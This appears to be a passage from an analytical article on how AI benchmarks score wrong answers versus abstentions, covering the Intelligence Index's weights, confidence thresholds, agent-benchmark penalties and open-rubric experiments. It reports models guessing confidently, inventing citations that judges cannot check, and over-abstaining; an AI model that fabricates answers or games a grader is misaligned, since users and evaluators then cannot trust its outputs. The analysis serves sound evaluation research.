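The list of leading benchmarks has changed quickly since the audit. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by combining several benchmarks into a single score called the Intelligence Index, dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026 and GPQA in September. In October it replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. VentureBeat attributed the January overhaul to leading models becoming too good for the old tests to distinguish between them, not to how those tests scored abstentions.

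The table shows the Index's current version, 5.0.1.

| Part of the Index | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | passing set criteria and winning comparisons with other models |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 15% | a weighted set of criteria, with zero for failing an essential one |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | passing every test |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computing tasks) | 10% | passing every test |
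| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 10% | a correct answer |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | a correct answer |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | a correct answer |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 5% | a low hallucination rate |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | share of objectives completed, with zero for breaking a safeguard |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | meeting every criterion |

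Pass-or-fail tests make up 60% of the Index. Three others, making up 35%, allow partial credit. Only the remaining 5% directly scores an abstention above a wrong answer. HLE-Diamond still prompts models for their confidence, but the Index counts only whether the answer is right.

A 5% weight is enough to affect the ranking, because lowering a model's hallucination rate by 20 percentage points adds one point if nothing else changes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

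But other scores may well change, because a more cautious model may also give up on tasks it would sometimes have completed. Suppose a developer cuts the hallucination rate by 36 points, which adds 1.8 points to the Index. If the same caution lowers the pass rate by three percentage points across the pass-or-fail tests, the model loses the 1.8 points it gained. OpenAI's 2025 preprint contrasts this problem with models' habit of beginning too many replies with "Certainly". One extra test can discourage that habit because dropping the word hardly affects other scores, whereas abstaining lowers scores on most of the main tests.

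### When one more guess raises the Index

The two AA-Omniscience parts pull in different directions, and together they imply a confidence threshold. Let C be the share of questions a model answers correctly and H its hallucination rate. The two parts contribute

10C + 5(1 − H)

points to the Index. Suppose the model starts answering a small extra share of questions, ε, on which it used to abstain, and has a probability p of being right on them. Its accuracy rises by εp, which adds 10εp points.

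Its hallucination rate rises for two reasons. There are more wrong answers, and there are fewer responses that were not correct, which is the number the rate divides by. For small ε, the increase is

ε × (1 − p + pH) / (1 − C)

and it costs five times that amount. The gain exceeds the cost when 2p(1 − C) > 1 − p + pH, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2(1 − C) + (1 − H))

If the model gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, an extra guess raises its expected score only when the guess is more than 67% likely to be right. An error penalty of 2 would set the same threshold, which is stricter than the 50% implied by net score.

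| Accuracy (C) | Hallucination rate (H) | An extra guess pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 4% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 91% |
| 79% | 57% | 118% |

The last row, which uses Claude Fable 5.2's figures on AA-Omniscience, has a threshold that no answer can meet. With these figures, the model would lower its total even if it replaced an abstention with an answer that was certain to be correct.

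Out of 100 questions, a model with these figures gets 79 right and 12 wrong and abstains on nine (counting partial answers as abstentions). It earns 7.90 points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, which earns it another 2.14, for a total of 10.04. If it instead answers one of those nine correctly, it earns 8.00 points for accuracy. But the same 12 errors are now divided by 20, so the hallucination rate rises to 60%, the second part falls to 2.00, and the total drops to 10.00.

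This happens whenever H is greater than 2(1 − C). At 79% accuracy the limit is 42%, well below any hallucination rate consistent with Fable 5.2's rounded scores. The loss is only 0.04 points for each 1% of the questions, so a developer would gain little by hiding correct answers. The formula still works badly for highly accurate models, because each remaining error counts more when a model misses fewer questions. Subtracting half a point for each wrong answer, instead of using the hallucination rate, would remove the problem and set the threshold at 33% for every model.

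The formula can also reverse a ranking. The cautious Gemini 4 model in the earlier illustration, with 60% correct and a hallucination rate of 4%, had a net score of 58, below Fable 5.2's 67. Under the Index's weights, the cautious model scores 10.8 points and Fable 5.2 about 10.0. A model that abstained on every question would score 5.0.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the two parts 8% and 4%, the same two-to-one ratio, so the thresholds were the same then. The thresholds apply only within AA-Omniscience. On HLE-Diamond or CritPt, a guess with any chance of being right still raises the expected score.

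### Penalties in agent benchmarks

When a model works as an agent, using software and producing files, a bad guess can do damage as well as mislead. Several agent benchmarks therefore penalise harmful or invented work, usually by scoring the task zero.

AutomationBench-AA tests agents in simulated business software such as email and customer records. It divides its checks into objectives, which the agent must complete, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

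This rewards caution once an agent has completed some of its objectives. Suppose it has completed 60% of them and is considering a step that would complete another 20% but might break a guardrail. Continuing raises its expected score only if the step is more than 75% likely to be safe, since 0.75 × 80 = 60. But because the score never falls below zero, an agent that has completed nothing gets the same score for deleting the wrong customer's records as for stopping.

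Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that is not part of the Index, goes further by reducing the score for a whole task to zero if the work contains a single material hallucination. Agents read case documents and write memos and similar papers, which three language models judge against a list of criteria, typically 55. A separate check looks for hallucinations, defined as claims that contradict the case documents, cite content they don't contain, or have no basis in them. One model lists possible hallucinations, and another re-examines each and can dismiss it.

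Artificial Analysis added this rule with Harvey, a legal AI company, after Harvey studied human preferences. When legal experts compared two otherwise comprehensive responses, they named hallucinations in one as one of the main reasons for preferring the other. This matters for RLHF because it suggests that people with enough expertise can prefer work without invented claims, though it doesn't show that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

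The hallucination rule doesn't always favour leaving a gap, because the main score also requires a submission to meet every criterion. Suppose one criterion requires the date a contract ends and the agent can't find it. If it leaves the date out, it fails that criterion and scores zero. It also scores zero if it invents a date and the judges notice, so it loses nothing by inventing one. The rule does discourage invented claims that no criterion requires. A secondary score allows one or two missed criteria but no material hallucinations, so leaving the date out is safer under that score.

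An agent can also abandon a Harvey task by using a tool that ends the run. Artificial Analysis provides similar tools in AA-Briefcase and another benchmark, GDPval-AA. They are the closest these tests come to an "I don't know" option, but the prompts restrict them to impossible tasks, such as those missing a necessary file, and include the instruction "Do not use it to escape difficulty". On Harvey LAB-AA, an abandoned task scores zero, the same as one with a material hallucination.

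MLCR-AA, a test of reading long medical records, comes closer to rewarding honesty about missing information. A response passes only if it names any gap in the records that affects the conclusion and doesn't contradict the records. It can therefore get full credit for correctly stating that the records don't settle something, but not for admitting that the model can't work out an answer the records contain.

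Artificial Analysis has also changed the main score in its Decision Index, a separate ranking of models that make decisions such as classifying documents. Version 2, released in November 2026, scores each question from 0 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A right answer scores above 50 and a wrong one below, and the model's confidence determines how far from 50. Two of the index's six tests also include an option to decline or to answer "I don't know", worded in ten different ways so that models can't learn to recognise one wording.

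Rewarding confidence this way favours honesty only if the formula is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. If points changed linearly with stated confidence, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best on average by claiming to be certain. Still, the change shows that a company can include calibration in a headline number.

### Why answering stays favoured

Accuracy is easy to understand and requires no judgement about how bad an error is. Any score that penalises errors has to set the size of the penalty, and that choice can decide which model ranks first, as in the earlier comparison of Fable 5.2 with the cautious Gemini model. A benchmark's creators would have to defend the penalty they chose to the companies whose models came second.

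The right price also depends on the user. The OpenAI preprint calls a penalty that reflects real harm impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the people using it. If the test doesn't state the penalty, no single model can be best for everyone, unless it is always right. (Stating the penalty in each question is one proposed solution.)

Pass-or-fail scoring is reasonable for some tasks. SWE-bench runs tests on a model's code, and the code either passes or doesn't. A user with the same tests would quickly discover a bad attempt, so a failed attempt may do little more harm than no attempt. The scoring becomes misleading when users have no such tests, because a faulty repair that looks finished gets the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find the fault.

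The case for requiring an answer is stronger still for elementary tasks like those in *Humanity's First Exam*, a new Google DeepMind benchmark (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It defines reliability as consistently producing correct outputs. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged only about 86% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts at four related prompts. By this definition, a model that admits it can't read a sign is no more reliable than one that misreads it. This definition makes sense for tasks most people find easy, but it leaves out the reliability that comes from knowing when to abstain.

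Head-to-head comparisons create a different problem. In AA-Briefcase, language models compare the quality of two agents' analysis and presentation, so a thin but honest report has to beat a fuller one that may contain made-up material. Separate judges check the work against set criteria, but they don't receive the source files it cites. They are instructed to judge whether citations are present, specific and well-formed, and not to fail an item just because they can't check the source.

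An agent could therefore get credit for an invented citation in the right format, unless the criterion contains enough information to show that the citation is fake. In the earlier formula for imperfect raters, this is a low chance of catching errors, which weakens any penalty. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the Index, three times as much as non-hallucination.

Companies can also turn a more careful test back into a binary one by choosing which number to quote. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, records correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that developers often use its accuracy as the headline figure, against its creators' intentions.

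They ran two OpenAI models on it to show what accuracy leaves out:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.08 points, and GPT-5-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. People who disagree widely about how much to penalize errors can therefore still agree on which of these models is better.

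According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, also ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. But binary grading gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score, and WildBench may score the wrong answer higher.

But the ranking doesn't set the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 0.01 satisfies it, and so does a penalty of 100, which would make a model answer only when it was more than 99% sure. So the Model Spec is enough to reject accuracy as a complete measure of a good model, but not to choose a replacement.

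### Do the scores steer training?

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing, and that models keep guessing because developers rely on benchmark scores when they build and choose models.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, and OpenAI has published results on those three as well as IFEval and MATH. The companies evidently consider these scores worth advertising, but the cited documents don't describe anyone choosing one version of a model over another because of its score, or rejecting a more cautious version because its accuracy was lower.

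Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may know how the company makes such decisions. That gives their claim some weight, but they don't describe a particular decision that others could examine.

Artificial Analysis also acts as if developers might tune their models to its tests. It based 60% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index on private questions or answers, and increased the private share of the Decision Index to guard against gaming. This is indirect evidence that the scores matter to developers. It has little to do with guessing in particular, because private tests keep models from memorising the answers, but a model that has learned to guess can still do so.

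Some releases are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that developers care only about accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which gave about half as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience as Gemini 3 Pro and had almost the same accuracy. Neither company had a reason to release its model based on accuracy on these tests alone, though both models may have scored higher on other tests that mattered more to the companies.

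The Gemini result might be an effect of better scoring, because Artificial Analysis had added AA-Omniscience to the Index in January 2026. But Google released the new model only about a month later, so it was probably already working on the problem. GPT-5.5, released in April, still gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 86% of the questions it didn't get right, so the new incentive hadn't changed every company's models.

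There is better evidence that binary scoring encourages guessing when developers use it directly as a training reward. In the controlled experiments described earlier, models trained that way almost stopped abstaining. Many developers train models on mathematics and programming problems and check the answers the same way benchmarks do, so a model could learn to guess even if its developers ignored leaderboards.

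Leaderboards plausibly influence which models companies release, but this is still an inference. A laboratory could test it by publishing the accuracy and abstention rates of the versions it considered before a release, including those it rejected. If the laboratory regularly rejected versions with fewer errors because their accuracy was slightly lower, that would be direct evidence of the effect.

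## Tests of scoring that penalises wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version of that choice. They added a safeguard against guessing to four finished models and checked which scoring methods would favour keeping it. They trained no models, so the experiment doesn't show whether better scoring would lead companies to build models that guess less.

### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

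Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers are consistent. The user gets the first answer if they are, and "I don't know" if they aren't. A model that invents a birthday will often invent a different one the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's.

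Kalai and colleagues first used a closed rubric, meaning that the questions didn't mention how errors would count. Their scores at penalties of 0 and 1 imply these results, give or take about a point:

| Model | Alone: correct / abstained / wrong | With the safeguard: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 1% / 28% | 61% / 30% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 7% / 44% | 42% / 44% / 14% |
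| Grok 4 | 49% / 4% / 47% | 36% / 49% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 33% / 30% | 34% / 46% / 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would leave it out.

Even a small penalty reverses that decision. With the safeguard, Grok 4 gave 13 fewer correct answers and 32 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 points. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.2 and 0.5. With a penalty of 1, all four models therefore score higher with the safeguard, even when the questions don't state the penalty.

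### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues then switched to an open rubric, meaning they told the model how the test scores errors and abstentions. Instead of deducting 1, 3 or 9 points for an error, they gave credit of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 points, respectively, for abstaining. When there was no penalty, they instructed the model never to abstain. Each cell below shows the score without the safeguard, then with it.

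| Model | No penalty, closed | No penalty, open | Penalty of 1, closed | Penalty of 1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. A closed rubric doesn't state whether wrong answers are penalised, so a cautious system abstains and loses accuracy. With an open rubric, the system can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is one, so a developer no longer has to choose between a good accuracy score and a system that admits when it doesn't know.

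The gain at zero penalty comes from a different procedure, though. The model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree, because the rule forbids abstaining. This raised accuracy by only one or two points, but that left no reason to omit the safeguard.

Stating a penalty also made the models more careful when no safeguard was used. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose.

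The models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The safeguard may not be enough at these penalties either, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. Applying a penalty of 3 to the closed-rubric results with the safeguard gives Gemini 3 Pro about +0.34, GPT-5 about zero, Grok 4 about −0.09 and Opus 4.5 about −0.26.

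### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini when told to guess

An open rubric can also change which model looks more knowledgeable. Under the closed rubric, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA but made far more errors. Kalai and colleagues then reran both models with instructions to guess.

| Model | Rubric | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
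| GPT-5-mini | open, no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | open, no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini moved 1.6 points ahead. It had apparently known slightly more all along, and its caution had hidden this.

The same figures show that the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it stopped abstaining, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but gained only six correct ones, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. Those answers would raise its score only if the penalty for a wrong one were below about 0.1.

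### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Open rubrics work best if models adjust to the number in the prompt. Most independent tests have found that they hardly do.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models from 2024 multiple-choice questions and told them the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6–42% of questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When the researchers replaced the science question with a plain gamble between four options, the models refused 93–99% of the time. Evidently, the models could work out the better choice when that was the whole task, but usually did not when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

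Models scored better when one call answered the question, another estimated confidence and a third decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, the average GPQA score for six models rose from −3.5 to −1.3. That is a large improvement, but refusing every question would have scored higher, at zero. Listing the same steps in a single prompt made almost no difference.

Newer models did no better in two later tests. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models school mathematics, medical and science questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

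Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on question sets including HLE, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models' abstention rates barely changed with the penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer. The researchers then withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, this improved all ten models' scores, but every model still scored worse than one that always abstained, because their stated confidence was too high for the threshold to exclude enough wrong answers.

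These results seem to conflict with the *Nature* experiment, in which stating the rule did change behaviour, possibly because Kalai and colleagues gave credit for abstaining, whereas the other teams gave zero for abstaining and deducted points for errors. The two schemes are equivalent in theory, but models may respond to them differently.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of scoring on GPT-5 mini with PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. In their standard prompt, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model was more than 70% likely to be right. When the model abstained, they then made it guess to see which errors it had avoided. It had abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong.

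Raising the penalty to 100 lifts the threshold above 99%, but the model still caught about the same share of its errors (47%). Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. Since "I don't know" then earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the model should have abstained on every question, but it still gave 68% of the correct answers it could have given.

Credit for abstaining can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues also ran a small-scale test with stated penalties and found similar performance. The type of question may matter too, since mathematics and multiple-choice questions always seem answerable, while SimpleQA asks for obscure facts.

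Moon used the *Nature* wording on 12 checkpoints of small open models and found that the threshold hardly affected how often they abstained. Adding the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention to 91%, but even with that line, increasing the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, increasing the threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

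Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still changed their abstention rate on ordinary questions by less than four percentage points.

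Models make some use of their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict when each of four models would abstain. But models have difficulty matching that confidence to the stated threshold, and they can also be too cautious. Moon notes that in the same study GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

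A single abstention rate therefore can't show that a model follows an open rubric. A tester has to vary the stated penalty and check that abstention rises with it. Abstention rose slightly for the models in the *Nature* paper, but not for the small models in Moon's study.

### Negative marking in exams

OpenAI notes that some standardised tests have long taken points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues call such penalties common in human exams, while *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) calls them rare. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which draws on education research, reports that penalties can reveal abilities that accuracy misses, but that drawbacks such as test anxiety have limited their use. Test anxiety shouldn't be a problem for language models, since they don't get anxious about tests. These works cite exams as a precedent but don't measure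 how well penalties work on students.

The usual exam penalty is also too small to make a capable model abstain. A wrong answer to a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) of a point, so a blind guess scores zero on average. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, and answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 25%. A test-taker who can rule out even one option therefore scores higher on average by answering.

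Spain's residency exam for doctors, the MIR, gives three points for a correct answer and takes one away for a wrong one. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) scored four open models on 1,552 questions from eight years of the exam. They didn't tell the models the rule, and instead used the models' confidence to decide afterwards which answers to leave blank. Leaving answers blank never improved a score, because even the least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time, the point at which guessing breaks even. The exam would therefore reward a model for giving an answer with a 30% chance of being right, even though a doctor would have little reason to trust it.

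A penalty may also leave a leaderboard's order unchanged. If no model abstains, a model with accuracy c scores c − L(1 − c), which rises with c whatever the penalty L, so the most accurate model still comes first. *Check The Scoreboard* tested 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks and found that rankings under negative marking stayed close to those for accuracy. The GPT models it tested rarely abstained. Penalties can reorder a leaderboard only if some models are better than others at choosing which questions to skip.

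### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be, and that closed rubrics are therefore closer to ordinary use. Their results suggest a partial answer, since a penalty of 1 favoured the safeguard even under the closed rubric. A benchmark could report both kinds of score, one for how well a model follows instructions about risk and one for what it does without them. The closed version would still need a penalty that suits its questions.

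Models may also learn to recognise exam instructions without becoming more honest elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues argue that closed accuracy tests already keep models "always in exam mode", and that stating the scoring rule lets them tell an exam from ordinary use. That is plausible, but habits learned from stated rules can be fragile.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which wasn't used in training, the model answered about 1% of questions. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to at least 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same line still made it answer 93% of questions. A model could therefore score well on an open-rubric test even if a small change to the prompt made the behaviour disappear.

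Stating one penalty for a whole test also ignores that some errors do much more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked the one where a mistake would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on 25 people's judgements.

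Half of the questions call for a refusal, and refusing any of the others normally costs two points. If the error cost is L, answering an answerable question pays when

p ≥ (L − 2) / (L + 1)

The threshold is 50% when the penalty for an error is 5, and about 86% when the penalty is 20. Penalising unnecessary refusals lowers the threshold, which is reasonable if a refusal means the user has to look for help elsewhere.

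Higher accuracy didn't always lead to a higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the questions that called for refusal, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Its overall score was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735, on a scale from 0 to 1).

The models were also poor at judging severity. A simple hint about refusing raised Qwen3.7 Plus's score from 0.663 to 0.768, but an instruction to consider the risk of each question raised it only to 0.666. The effect of that instruction varied across the four models that received it. These results are a reason to tell the model how serious an error would be instead of leaving it to infer this, although Lei and colleagues didn't test prompts that did so for each question.

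Hedged answers are harder to fit in, because Kalai and colleagues sort every response as correct, wrong or an abstention. They say they kept the scheme simple on purpose and would like later versions to handle replies such as "I would guess". One of the exam schemes in *Check The Scoreboard* already gives some credit for doubt. The test-taker attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer:

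| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67–80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | above 80% |

A model that labels its guesses as guesses does better under this scheme than one that states everything confidently. But a low-confidence answer can't lose points, so abstaining never scores better than giving one. The scheme suits uses where a doubtful answer is better than none.

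Companies may also worry that users prefer a confident product. *Check The Scoreboard* compared its rankings with LLM Arena, where users vote for the responses they prefer. A scheme that tells a model when it is wrong and lets it try again most often gave the closest match to the votes. This suggests users value a model that can correct itself, but it doesn't show whether they would accept more abstentions.

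An open rubric tests whether a model can be cautious when asked, so a company could score well and still sell a chatbot that answers confidently by default. This makes the reform easier for companies to accept, but they could also adopt it without making their chatbots guess less in ordinary conversations.

### Who uses such scoring

Some developers and testers already penalise errors without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues cite the net score in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. AA-Omniscience uses the same score, and it would become an open-rubric test if one sentence in its prompt stated the points for each outcome.

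Researchers have taken up the idea faster. Moon's study tests the rule directly, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026) works out mathematically how the confidence threshold affects the number of examples a learner needs.

Cost may slow wider use of open rubrics. According to the guide to the *Nature* experiment, a tester can run a closed-rubric test once and rescore the same answers at any penalty. With an open rubric, the answers depend on the stated penalty, so the tester must run the test again for each penalty. The four-model experiment cost $2,779, including the safeguard and grading. That is affordable for a test of short questions, but running a long agent benchmark at four penalties would cost far more.
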